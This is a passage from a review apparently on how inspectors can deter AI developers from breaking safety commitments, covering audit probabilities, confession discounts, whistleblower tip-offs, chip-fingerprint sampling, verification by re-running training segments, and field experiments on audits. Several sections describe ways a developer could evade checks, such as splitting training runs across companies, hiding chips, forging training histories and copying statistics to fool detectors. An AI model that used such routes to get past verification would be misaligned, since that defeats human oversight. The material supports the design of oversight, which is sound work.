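A developer may discover that it has accidentally broken a commitment, for instance because a software update disabled a safeguard. If reporting the breach brings the full $1 billion penalty and hiding it brings only a 25% chance of the same penalty, the developer will hide it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) made the standard case for lower penalties when offenders report themselves.

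In the running example, hiding a breach costs a developer $250 million on average when the inspection probability is 25%. If confessing costs $240 million, the developer prefers to confess. This discount does not encourage deliberate breaches, because the developer gains only $200 million from a breach. In general, the penalty for a confessed breach must be at least the gain G, to deter the breach, and at most p × d × F, to make confession worthwhile. At the minimum inspection probability of 20%, both limits equal $200 million, which leaves no room for a discount. An inspector that does not know G needs a margin above this minimum anyway, and that margin makes a discount possible.

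Confessions also save a few inspections. If 10 of 100 developers confess, the inspector has to visit 25% of the remaining 90, which saves 2.5 visits, or $5 million. The more important benefit for AI is that the developer repairs the safeguard sooner.

The discount for confessing has to end before the inspector announces whom it will visit. Otherwise, a developer could breach, wait, and confess only if it is picked. It would then pay $240 million a quarter of the time, or $60 million on average, for a gain of $200 million. The incentive to confess also depends on how long records last. If traces of the breach vanish after a month, the developer has no reason to confess in the second month, but if they last a year, hiding the breach remains risky all year.

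An inspector also needs to keep visiting developers that confess. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, inspections pause after a firm confesses, and this works because the firm has only one thing to hide. An AI developer has many commitments, and could confess to a small breach to keep inspectors away from a large one.

### Tip-offs from staff

Developers have less control over what their employees reveal than over test scores or incident reports. Outside tips already guide inspectors in other industries. Varas and colleagues mention that customer complaints often trigger restaurant inspections. In an extension of their model, bad news about a firm often leads to more frequent inspections.

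Suppose that an employee tips off the inspector in 30% of breaches and, falsely, in 1% of compliant cases. With a 2% breach rate, the chance that a breach has occurred rises to 38% after a tip-off. If the earlier warning sign is also present, and the two are independent, the chance rises to 86%. Inspecting after every tip-off would by itself give each breach an expected penalty of $300 million, enough to deter it.

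How often a breach leads to a tip-off depends on how many people know about it. If each person independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three people and 40% with ten. A developer can reduce the risk of a tip-off by telling fewer people, but breaches that require many engineers will be hard to keep quiet. The developer can also threaten employees with dismissal or lawsuits. If that cuts each person's chance of reporting to 1%, the chance of a tip-off with ten people falls to less than 10%, so legal protection for informants may help as much as a large increase in inspections.

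Some AI employees are willing to speak out. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for US support for tools to pace AI development. But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the same message, and signing a statement your employer supports is much less risky than reporting your employer to an inspector.

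Rewards would encourage more tip-offs, including false ones. If the share of compliant cases that drew a false tip-off rose from 1% to 10%, while 30% of breaches still drew a true one, only about 6% of tip-offs would be true. Paying informants only after an inspection confirms the breach would limit this problem. Random visits also protect informants. If the inspector came only after tip-offs, the developer would know from every visit that somebody had talked.

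### A calendar with triggers and automated checks

Brundage and colleagues recommend regular deep reviews, extra reviews after releases and incidents, and automated monitoring. This schedule fits the theory well as a way to keep information current. They also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. A developer that needs a valid conclusion to keep lighter safeguards or an important customer would then have a reason to request a new audit after changing its model, and the inspector would not have to discover the change. A public release is also a good trigger because a developer cannot hide it. Incidents and the internal use of a powerful model before any release are easier to hide.

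The schedule is weaker as a deterrent because none of its three methods is a random visit. If evidence of a breach lasts one month, two announced reviews a year leave ten months in which a developer can breach without either review finding evidence. Two surprise visits would catch such a breach about 15% of the time. Automated monitoring covers those ten months for whatever it monitors, if the developer cannot alter it. For everything else, keeping a year of records and making an average of 0.22 surprise visits per developer would add only about $450,000 a year in inspection costs.

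*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares similar options for auditors who work for the developer and report to its board. Annual audits are standard for high-risk areas in other industries, and companies can sustain them. However, Gomez and colleagues cite figures of six months for training computation to double and about 110 days between major model releases. At that pace, a developer releases about three major models between annual audits. They therefore think annual audits best suit governance and stable technical systems.

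Quarterly audits would be more up to date, but each one takes several weeks and draws staff away from safety work. Gomez and colleagues find that they are rarely documented, even in high-risk industries, and suggest using them selectively, for example after major incidents. They also describe rapid reviews for sudden problems. These give limited assurance within six to eight weeks, up to half the time between releases. Continuous auditing is faster but needs a large initial investment, specialist staff, strong data security and people to supervise the automated system.

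These arguments mainly concern how quickly findings become outdated and how much work audits create. They also apply to outside inspectors, but they don't establish how often a developer must face a possible visit to be deterred. As the example with year-long records shows, an annual review may be more than enough for deterrence even if it is too rare to keep information current. If traces vanish within a week, even quarterly reviews will be far too rare to deter anyone.

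### Inspectors who never leave

A commentary in AI Frontiers proposes removing the gaps between visits by having the United States and China place permanent inspectors inside each other's leading AI laboratories to verify an agreed slowdown. Under this arrangement, called "whole-lab inspection", the inspectors could enter offices and data centers, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. They could use AI systems to search this material for possible violations.

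Permanent inspectors would make window dressing much harder, because there would be no inspection date to prepare for. They would also have lasting records to search, and the plan needs no new technology. The direct cost looks modest compared with the harm a breach could cause. If a laboratory needed thirty inspectors at $500,000 a year each, they would cost $15 million a year. Preventing one breach with $1 billion of expected harm would justify that expense for more than sixty years.

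But even inspectors who are always present have to choose which logs to read and which employees to question, and they may stop looking carefully if they expect everyone to comply. The inspection game then applies to their attention instead of their visits. AI Frontiers suggests that they concentrate on the jobs that use the most computing power. This is sensible, but a developer could try to avoid scrutiny by splitting a large job into many small ones, so inspectors would also need to examine some small jobs at random. Inspectors who work beside a laboratory's staff for years may also become reluctant to accuse them. Rotating inspectors regularly would help, though new ones would know less about the laboratory.

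The most serious objection is that inspectors could learn developers' secrets. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal these through employees, cyberattacks and compromised hardware, so inspectors from a rival country would change little. This seems too optimistic. Inspectors with access to all the code and messages could obtain nearly everything at once, whereas spies obtain only some information, after a delay and at some risk. Developers evidently still believe they have secrets worth keeping, since OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that even publishing test scores helps competitors. The objection is weaker if the inspectors work for the developer's own government, or for an independent body that reports only whether the developer has kept its commitments.

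AI Frontiers also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads for more than two decades. Counting warheads is easier than deciding whether a training job counts as forbidden research, because both sides can agree on what a warhead is, while classifying a training job requires judgment. A government that wanted to cheat could also help its laboratories prepare misleading logs. The commentary asserts that inspectors would notice unapproved training runs, but reports no trial and gives no estimate of the detection rate.

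A country could also run a secret project somewhere else. AI Frontiers proposes looking for one by comparing chip makers' production and sales records with the computing power that laboratories declare, and by checking satellite images and electricity use. If the numbers did not match, inspectors would need a right to make short-notice visits to undeclared sites, which arms-control agreements call challenge inspections.

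## Models and sampling calculations built for AI developers

A few researchers have built models specifically for AI developers instead of adapting older ones. Some model AI companies and auditors as players in a game, while others calculate how many computer chips or pieces of a training run an inspector must examine to expose a false claim.

### Paying auditors for the breaches they catch

The inspection game treats the detection rate d as fixed, but an auditor can raise it by spending more on tools and staff. In *Both eyes open*, Bova (2024) asks how a government should pay private auditors when it cannot tell good ones from bad.

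The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and the government requires every company to use an auditor. Each auditor first chooses whether to be good or poor. A good auditor detects an unsafe company with probability 0.6, and a poor one never does. Without government money, a good auditor loses 1, in arbitrary units, while a poor auditor breaks even. Each company sees which kind of auditor it has before it decides whether to develop its systems safely.

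In one model, companies compete in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market first. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that would lose it the prize. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

In Bova's main example, skipping safety work makes development 1.5 times as fast and brings a 60% risk of disaster. Under a poor auditor, the payoff formulas give two safe companies 49 each and two unsafe companies 30 each, so both companies would be better off if both were safe. But a company that is safe while its rival is not loses the prize and ends up with −1, so both skip the safety work. Under a good auditor, safety is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival is unsafe, a safe company can expect 39, because the auditor often slows the rival, while an unsafe one would get only 25.

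Bova's "dilemma zone" is the range of conditions in which companies act unsafely but would do better as a pair if both acted safely. When skipping safety work makes development 1.5 times as fast, the zone covers disaster risks from about 33% to 78%. At lower risks, the two companies do better as a pair by racing, and at higher risks they choose safety even without an auditor.

The government could pay auditors a bounty for catching unsafe companies, or it could pay every auditor and take the money back from any that misses a breach. The table shows what an auditor earns under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

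| How companies behave | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Withdrawable payment: good auditor | Withdrawable payment: poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most in the dilemma zone, where companies behave well only if they see that their auditor is good. Under the bounty scheme, a good auditor there finds no unsafe companies and cannot recover the cost of its tools. Raising the bounty doesn't solve this, because although a bounty above about 1.67 would make good auditing profitable while every company was unsafe, companies would respond by behaving well and the auditors' income would stop.

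Bova calculates the long-run behavior of auditors and companies that imitate more successful peers and occasionally try something new. With the bounty, auditors stop investing in quality, and companies in the dilemma zone remain unsafe, as they would without auditors. Such rewards reduce breaches in the inspection game where both sides choose at the same time, but Bova's companies, like the offenders in Andreozzi's model, see the other side's choice before making their own.

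Bounties also give auditors a reason to exaggerate what they find. Bova warns that a reputation system can have the same effect if it ranks auditors by the number of breaches they report. The bug bounties that software companies pay outside researchers are different, because the companies offer them voluntarily and generally face no punishment for the flaws researchers find.

### Paying auditors unless they miss a breach

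The withdrawable payment works better because a good auditor keeps it when there is nothing to catch. Let g be the payment, r_h and r_l the profits of a good and a poor auditor before any payment, and p_l the poor auditor's detection rate. If companies are safe only under a good auditor, the good auditor earns r_h + g. The poor auditor faces two unsafe companies and keeps the payment only if it catches both, so it earns r_l + g × p_l² on average. Good auditing is more profitable if

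g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

With Bova's numbers, the payment has to exceed 1, the extra cost of being a good auditor. If poor auditors caught half of the unsafe companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

In the long-run calculation, many but not all auditors in the dilemma zone become good. Companies sometimes drift into being safe whatever their auditor does. A poor auditor then earns 1.2 and a good one 0.2, so auditors cut their spending, and unsafe companies eventually return. Adding a bounty makes matters worse. The scheme survives when bounties make up 10% of the incentives but breaks down at 20%.

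The government must also find out when an auditor has missed a breach. Bova assumes it always does, and acknowledges that this requires the government to monitor AI companies itself. If the government discovers only some of the misses, the payment to auditors must be much larger. Suppose good auditing costs $1 million more per company than poor auditing, and poor auditors catch nothing. If the government discovers half of the missed breaches, a poor auditor keeps its payment half the time, so the payment must exceed $2 million. If it discovers one in ten, the payment must exceed $10 million.

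Incident reports are a weak way to detect poor auditing, because a developer can skip a safeguard for months without causing visible harm. Having a second team repeat a random sample of audits would reveal more. The government could also fine auditors for negligence. Bova finds that a large enough penalty nearly eliminates poor auditing except where the risk of disaster is low. But if good auditors also risk large fines for honest mistakes, they may leave the market.

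### Slowing companies that should be fast

Bova uses "overregulation" for cases where auditing slows companies even though society would prefer them to take the risk. Overly generous payments cause more of it, because auditors then keep investing in quality outside the dilemma zone. A high detection rate can have the same effect. Bova finds that a detection rate of about 0.6 best matches companies' behavior to society's preferences in the model. This rate is a design choice and doesn't measure how well real auditors perform.

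Unlike private auditors, a government inspector with the same detection rate would make every company in the dilemma zone safe, but it would also keep punishing companies outside the zone. Private auditors stop investing when good auditing is no longer profitable, and Bova regards this as a useful fail-safe when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is.

This conclusion depends heavily on what counts as a loss to society. In the basic model, society's welfare is the sum of the companies' payoffs, and a disaster harms only the company that causes it. Bova illustrates the result with language models, supposing a disaster risk of around 50% and a fourfold gain in speed from skipping safety work. Auditing would then mainly cause overregulation, because two such companies would be better off both being safe only if the risk exceeded 75%. Few people outside the industry would accept a 50% risk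 of disaster if the harm to them wasn't counted.

Bova also considers versions in which a disaster hurts other companies or the public. When the public harm is large, for example 20% of the benefit of getting the technology as soon as possible, overregulation is no longer an important concern. In the running example, a breach causes $1 billion of expected harm and earns the developer $200 million, so a rule-setter should worry much more about missed breaches than about delays.

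Auditing also becomes less effective in the model when the number of AI companies is reduced to 10, because their behavior becomes less predictable. Reducing the number of auditors from 50 to 10 has no effect. Bova concedes that auditing may be insufficient with so few companies, which is a serious limitation because the industry has only a handful of frontier developers. The model also assumes that companies imitate whichever rival did well last year, but frontier developers may plan ahead instead.

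### How many tests an auditor should run

A breach may also be a matter of degree. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, a company decides how thoroughly to make a trained model forget people's data. The paper measures this with ε (epsilon), which is zero when the model behaves exactly as if it had never seen the data and grows as more traces remain. Thorough forgetting damages the model's performance more when the company has more data to delete.

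The auditor chooses how many tests to run, m, each of which costs k. If the company fails any of them, it pays a fine F and has to bring the deletion up to a minimum standard. A single test misses the remaining traces with probability of about e^(−ε), so the auditor detects them with probability 1 − e^(−mε). The model treats the fine as income for the auditor. Another test is worth its cost as long as the extra chance of collecting the fine is worth more than k, which gives

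m = ln(F × ε / k) / ε

If ε is at or below k / F, the auditor runs no tests. The table shows the results when the fine is 20 times the cost of a test.

| Remaining traces (ε) | Chance that one test detects them | Tests the auditor runs | Overall chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | none | none |
| 0.10 | 10% | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 13% | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.50 | 39% | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1.00 | 63% | 3.0 | 95% |

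The auditor runs the most tests when deletion is moderately poor. It ignores very small breaches because it would rarely catch them, and it needs only a few tests to catch large ones. When people request more deletions, the company deletes data less thoroughly to protect its model, which makes its failures easier to find. The auditor can therefore run fewer tests if the fine is high. In the paper's simulations, with a fine of 20 times the cost of a test, the number of tests starts to fall once the company has to delete about 4.5% of its training data. With a low fine, the auditor keeps adding tests as requests increase.

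*Governing AI Forgetting* compares this with practice in China and Europe. China has large fines, many expected requests and new rules for less frequent audits, while Europe has milder fines and some countries there have increased their audits. This is weak evidence, since the two regions differ in many other ways.

Larger fines make the company more thorough in this game, as they did when an inspector kept part of each fine. In the simulations, though, most of the improvement comes before the fine reaches about twice the cost of a test.

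In the game, an auditor always gets a higher payoff by announcing the number of tests in advance than by keeping it secret, but that payoff includes fines. If the auditor cares enough about revenue, it announces fewer tests than it would run if the number were secret, and the company leaves more traces in the model. This outcome counts as more cost-effective, but it would be a bad one where a breach endangers the public. A safety inspector should therefore not depend on fines for its budget.

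The numbers come from a small experiment in which a model with 7,850 parameters learned to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images. The game also assumes that the tests are independent. Repeated tests on the same AI model may all miss the same problem, in which case the seventh test adds much less than the formula implies.

### How many chips to inspect

The game models assume detection rates or derive them from an idealized test. For one kind of breach, a secret training run, an inspector can calculate the rate by counting chips. Training a large model occupies many specialized chips for weeks or months, and the inspector needs to find only one of them.

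*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip record, at random moments, a fingerprint of the part of the AI model in its memory. The developer would have to keep a history of every training run, including data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, to explain the fingerprints. Inspectors would pick chips at random from a register of owners, read the fingerprints and check for tampering. A fingerprint from a prohibited run, or one that the developer cannot explain, would expose a breach.

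The number of chips to inspect in each round, n, is

n = [ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × M)))] × M / T

The table explains the symbols and gives the values for one of Shavit's examples, a projected model with 280 billion parameters.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P | desired chance of catching the run | 90% |
| H | calculations in the training run | 9.9 × 10²⁴ |
| a | calculations per chip per day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ |
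| T | length of the run | 365 days |
| C | chips that the developer owns | 100,000 |
| f | fingerprints per chip per day | 0.1 |
| M | time between rounds of inspection | 30 days |

The run needs H / a = 114,583 days of work by a single chip, or 314 chips (0.314% of the developer's total) for a year. In 30 days, each of these chips records at least one fingerprint with probability 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. A randomly chosen chip therefore provides evidence with probability 0.00314 × 0.95 = 0.00298. To reduce the chance of missing every such chip to 10%, the inspector needs ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00298), or about 771 inspections a year, which is about 63 in each 30-day round.

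Larger training runs are much easier to catch, as Shavit's results for a developer with 100,000 chips show.

| Training run | Chips needed to finish in a year | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 24,300 |
| PaLM | 82 | 2,980 |
| Projected model, 280 billion parameters | 314 | 771 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion parameters | 4,030 | 60 |

Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At the earlier figure of $500,000 per inspector, 771 inspections would cost less than $400,000, not counting the work of checking the training histories. The same method would need about 232 inspectors to catch a run of this size anywhere in the world, assuming 10 million faster chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

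A 90% chance of detection is also far more than deterrence requires in the running example, where 20% is enough. Setting P to 0.2 reduces inspections from 771 to 75. A 90% chance makes sense when the penalty is small, or when a single successful breach would be so harmful that the inspector wants to find it even if deterrence fails.

### Ways around the chip count

Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer improves a developer's chance of avoiding detection by less than 5%, because each chip then goes through more rounds of inspection. Splitting the training run among several companies works better. If ten companies with 100,000 chips each share the run equally and the inspector checks 771 chips at only one of them, the chance of detection falls from 90% to about 21%. To get back to 90%, the inspector has to treat the ten companies as one large owner and check about 7,700 chips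 across all of them.

Fingerprints from the first part of a prohibited run don't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit therefore guarantees the 90% only for runs at least twice as large as the limit. To catch smaller violations, or to catch a run before it finishes, an inspector must set a lower threshold and inspect more chips.

Hidden chips are a more serious problem. If the 314 chips are missing from the register, no number of inspections elsewhere will find them. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory, which is feasible because fewer than two dozen plants could make suitable ones in 2023. But by then companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Firmware, the built-in software that would record the fingerprints, also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other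 heavy computing such as climate modeling. Until it can, some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

The 2026 plan for permanent inspectors in American and Chinese laboratories needs no new chips, so it could start sooner, but it includes no comparable way to calculate the chance of catching a prohibited run.

Both approaches cover only some safety commitments. A training history can show how much computing a developer used and what data it trained on, and inspectors could test the finished model for dangerous abilities. But the history cannot show whether the developer's safeguards are running after release. Somebody who copies the finished model can also run it on ordinary consumer chips, which Shavit's system deliberately does not monitor.

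### Re-running random pieces of a training run

Shavit's method needs a reliable way to tell whether a developer's training history is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, and small hardware differences would still produce a slightly different model. Researchers had suggested re-running only parts of a training run, but others had found ways to forge histories that passed this check. Shavit left open how to design a secure and efficient check.

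Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, test a version of this idea for scientists who want to verify each other's work. The scientist divides a training run into segments of 50 steps and saves the state of the model at the start and end of each. During training, the scientist also publishes a short code computed from these saved states, which makes it impossible to change them later without detection. The verifier then picks k segments at random, re-runs them from their saved starting points, and checks whether each ends close to where the scientist claimed. (Here k is a number of segments, not the inspection cost.)

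Suppose that the scientist invented a share s of the segments. A randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − s, so the chance that the whole run passes is at most

(1 − s)^k

Nguyen and colleagues compared this bound with forged runs on three types of small neural network, checking ten segments each time.

| Share of the run that was invented | Predicted pass rate, at most | Measured pass rate |
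|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% comes from one type of network, on which 22 of 45 forged runs passed. In 21 of those runs, the verifier picked ten segments and none was invented, which was mostly bad luck. The other run shows a gap in the formula. The verifier picked a segment in which the scientist had honestly computed the first 35 of 50 steps, and the error was small enough to pass.

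The verifier must check 29 segments to have a 95% chance of catching a run in which a tenth of the segments are invented. Checking three is enough for the 20% detection rate in the running example. However, random checks work poorly against a breach confined to a single segment, such as planting a hidden behavior in a model. Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of finding such a breach by checking ten segments at 1.5% to 12% for their runs, which is too low to deter the developer in the running example.

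The system also looks for suspicious patterns in the statistics that a scientist reports. This check failed completely against invented runs because the forger copied statistics from genuine training. The best statistical detectors were barely better than chance at distinguishing them. An inspector who reads only a developer's charts and summaries could be fooled in the same way.

The whole procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because the verifier trains a comparison model. That would be impractical for a frontier model. Re-running the ten segments provides nearly all the benefit and takes less than 1.5 seconds, compared with roughly 6 to 25 seconds for a full training run of the mid-sized networks. But the verifier uses the comparison model to decide how large an error to tolerate, so an inspector of AI developers would need another way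 to set that limit.

The limit matters because honest runs can fail the check on re-run segments, as 3% did on one of the three network types. This is another reason to require a second, independent test before any fine.

The verifier must keep the choice of segments secret until the scientist has committed to the whole run, for the same reason that an inspector with a fixed number of inspections should wait for all the reports. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding separately for each segment whether to check it, so that earlier checks can't be used to predict later ones. The procedure as described also doesn't confirm that the segments belong to the model the scientist submits, although comparing the end of each segment with the start of the next would fix this.

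How well any of this works for frontier developers remains uncertain. The largest network tested had about 500,000 parameters, compared with 280 billion in Shavit's example. Nguyen and colleagues also tried only one kind of forgery and did not test records designed to survive a re-run, although a company with $200 million to gain would put much more effort into its forgeries.

Combining the two methods reduces the detection rate. If chip inspections find a prohibited run with probability 0.9, and re-running ten segments exposes a history that is one-tenth invented with probability 0.65, the chance that both succeed is about 59%. The penalty would then need to be at least $342 million to deter a breach worth $200 million, compared with $222 million for chip inspections alone.

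### Measuring the detection rate

The sampling formulas do not depend on how companies make decisions. If the register is complete, the draw is random and the records are genuine, 771 inspections have a 90% chance of finding the run in Shavit's example. Engineers and customs officials can test those conditions. Bova's results depend much more on behavior, so they are more useful for rejecting a payment scheme than for predicting how many companies will be safe. If bounties fail even against companies that merely imitate their rivals, a government would need a good reason to expect them to work against companies that plan ahead.

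For inspections that involve judgment, such as reviewing a capability test or a company's security, no formula gives d. Counting the breaches auditors find doesn't help, because nobody knows how many they missed. Bova points out that successful auditing makes the problem worse, because it leaves few incidents to learn from.

One solution is to plant breaches. With the developer's consent, an oversight body could disable a safeguard on a test system or falsify part of a log, then see whether the auditors notice. If they find 12 of 20 planted breaches, the best estimate of d is 0.6, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.81. The minimum inspection probability in the running example could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 56%. If they find 120 of 200, that range narrows to 30% to 38%. These estimates of d would probably still be too optimistic, because a dishonest developer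 would choose the breach it thought auditors were least likely to find.

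## Experiments with audit rates, penalties and auditor pay

In the formulas, raising p, d or F far enough deters every breach. Economists have changed these quantities in practice, mostly for people with far less at stake than an AI developer, such as village officials, taxpayers and factory owners.

### Raising the audit rate from 4% to 100%

The most direct test of the inspection probability took place in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, typically with about $8,800 of government money. Local officials could steal some of it by billing for materials that never arrived or for villagers' unpaid work. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, arranged for 283 randomly chosen villages to be told that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. The other 325 faced the usual chance of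 about 4%.

The villages heard this after they had set their budgets but before they bought any materials. During construction, auditors visited one village in each selected subdistrict to show that the threat was real, and read their findings aloud at a public meeting. The final audits came after Olken's team had measured the theft. Villages that auditors had already visited did no better than villages still awaiting their first audit, so the threat alone probably caused the improvement.

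To measure theft independently of the auditors, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much material it contained. The villagers did not know the engineers were coming. The team also surveyed local prices and wages, and built four short test roads to learn how much sand and rock is normally lost when nobody steals any. Missing spending is the gap between what a village reported spending and what the team estimated it spent.

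| Work covered | Missing spending, usual audit chance | Missing spending, certain audit | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road only | 27.7% | 19.2% | −8.5 points |
| Road and attached works, such as culverts | 29.1% | 19.9% | −9.1 points |

Olken concludes that the audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or 30% of its level in the villages where an audit was not certain. That is roughly $700 on a typical project. The estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the wider measure runs from about 1 to 17 points, and one alternative calculation for the road alone gives a reduction of only 4.8 points.

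The experiment tests the assumption that people respond to p. If d and F stayed the same, the expected penalty became 25 times as large, yet most of the theft continued. A single threshold for everyone doesn't easily explain this, since identical officials facing an all-or-nothing choice would either all have stopped or all have carried on. The result is easier to explain if officials differ in what they stand to gain and lose, or if they can steal a little less when the risk rises.

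Nearly all the missing money came from overstated quantities rather than inflated prices, which an auditor can easily check against the market. An AI developer might similarly report its test scores accurately, because an inspector can rerun the test, but exaggerate how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities.

### Why a fifth of the money still went missing

Auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of the problems were procedural. Half the villages had not kept their daily expense ledger properly, 38% had broken the rules for choosing suppliers, and 17% lacked some receipts. These problems may be suspicious, but they do not prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare.

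The auditors do not seem to have been bribed into writing worthless reports. Where they rated a village's paperwork one standard deviation better, the share of money missing was 5.5 percentage points lower. Their ratings of the road itself did not predict missing money. This difference gives some support for requiring AI developers to keep good records.

The detection rate d is therefore the chance that an inspector notices a breach multiplied by the chance that the evidence is strong enough to justify a penalty. Suppose an inspector notices 80% of breaches by the invented AI developer but can prove only a tenth of the breaches noticed. Then d is 0.08, and even if the inspector checks every report, the penalty must be at least $2.5 billion to deter a breach worth $200 million. This strengthens the case for treating missing records as a breach, because an inspector can immediately prove that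 a record is missing.

The penalty also seems to have mattered in Java. In audited villages whose heads faced reelection within two years, and so had more to lose from a bad audit, only about 6% of spending was missing. This fits the theory, in which p and F multiply each other, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because Olken did not assign the election dates at random.

Some officials apparently found another way to profit, by giving jobs to their relatives. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village government officials were 8 points more likely, compared with an average of 30% for all households. The auditors did not check who got the jobs. Officials may have hired relatives to build a better road, but Olken finds favoritism somewhat more likely.

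An AI developer that fears an inspection of its capability tests could likewise cut spending on internal security if nobody inspects that. An inspector who measures only compliance with the inspected commitment would then overstate the benefit of inspections. If inspections prevent a breach with $1 billion of expected harm but lead the developer to commit another with $300 million, they reduce expected harm by $700 million.

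### Villagers as monitors

Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the spending instead of auditors. In some villages, his team sent out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money, which raised attendance by about 40%. In others, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. Missing spending was 1.5 to 3 percentage points lower with these methods, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

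The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but had no effect on missing materials. Villagers' suspicions of corruption tracked missing materials better than missing wages, so ignorance probably does not explain the difference. Olken suggests that workers came to defend their own pay, whereas few people will quarrel with officials over a thicker road because everyone shares the benefit. If this is right, outsiders will be most useful for exposing breaches that hurt them personally. Customers may complain quickly when an AI service gets worse, but it is less clear who would complain if a developer neglected a safeguard that protects the general public.

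Each meeting received about 140 completed comment forms, but the forms raised the chance of serious action, such as demanding money back or replacing a supplier, by only 1.5 percentage points. Olken calculates that even if every such action had ended theft in that village, average missing spending would have fallen by less than one percentage point. The forms did reduce theft in some cases where schools handed them out instead of the village government, which could steer them to its supporters. For AI companies, this favors sending employees' tip-offs straight to the inspector rather than through a channel that management runs.

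### What a past audit teaches

Java's officials were responding to an audit they knew was coming. Brazil's national anticorruption program, which picks municipalities at random and audits how they spend federal money, shows what happens after an audit. *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs policy experiments, reports a sample of 1,949 municipalities between 2006 and 2013. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* reports 2,241 audits in those municipalities, so 292 were repeat audits.

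Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, find that a past audit reduces later corruption by 8%. The audit also makes later legal action 20% more likely, so a 5% chance, for example, would become 6%.

The theory assumes that people know p, d and F. If politicians in Brazil had known these values, and a past audit did not change the chance of another, being audited should not have changed their behavior much. The 8% reduction suggests that some politicians learned from the audit that corruption was riskier than they had thought. Avis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by fitting a model to the data. They attribute most of the reduction to a greater fear of consequences other than losing an election.

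In Java, by contrast, the prospect of an election seemed to matter a great deal, possibly because officials there had little to fear from the courts and voters were the main threat. AI companies have no voters, so the Brazilian result is more relevant to them. Suppose a developer believes the penalty is $800 million when it is actually $1 billion. With a 20% chance of inspection, it expects a penalty of $160 million instead of $200 million, and it breaks the commitment. Seeing a rival pay the full $1 billion would correct its mistake.

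The Brazilian effect is much smaller than the 30% reduction in Java. The comparison is rough because the two studies measure corruption differently, but an audit that is sure to happen soon plausibly deters more than the memory of an old one.

### Facts that somebody else reports

A Danish experiment shows that tax cheating depends strongly on who supplies the information. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) took a sample of more than 40,000 people, had half of them thoroughly audited and left the rest unaudited. The following year, they sent randomly chosen people in both groups a letter threatening an audit.

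The earlier audits and the letters affected the income that people reported themselves, but not the income that a third party, such as an employer, had already reported to the tax authority. Evasion of self-reported income was substantial, but hardly anyone had tried to hide income reported by a third party, so there was almost nothing to correct.

This supports the assumption that people respond to the chance of detection, and it shows where raising that chance is a waste of money. In the running example, an AI inspector with staff for 12 inspections cannot deter breaches of all 100 commitments. If outside records already cover 40 of them reliably, the inspector can concentrate on the other 60 and inspect the required 20% of them.

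Third-party reporting suits chip sales and rented computing power because someone other than the developer has records of them. It is usually unsuitable for capability results, since the developer runs the tests. The third party must also be independent. An employer has more reason to report an ordinary worker's wages than a cloud company does to report a developer in which it owns a large share. A developer that runs its own data centers may have no third party to report on it.

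### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to submit pollution audits by private auditors they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed this for a random group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements (back-checking).

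Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Under the new system, they reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment tests the assumption that d is a fixed property of an inspection. In Gujarat, d depended on who hired the auditor and whether anyone checked the auditor's work.

Suppose that an auditor chosen by the invented AI developer exposes 20% of breaches and an independent auditor exposes 80%. With a $1 billion penalty, the minimum inspection probability is 100% with the first auditor and 25% with the second. Even if a second team repeated every inspection at full price, the independent system would cost half as much.

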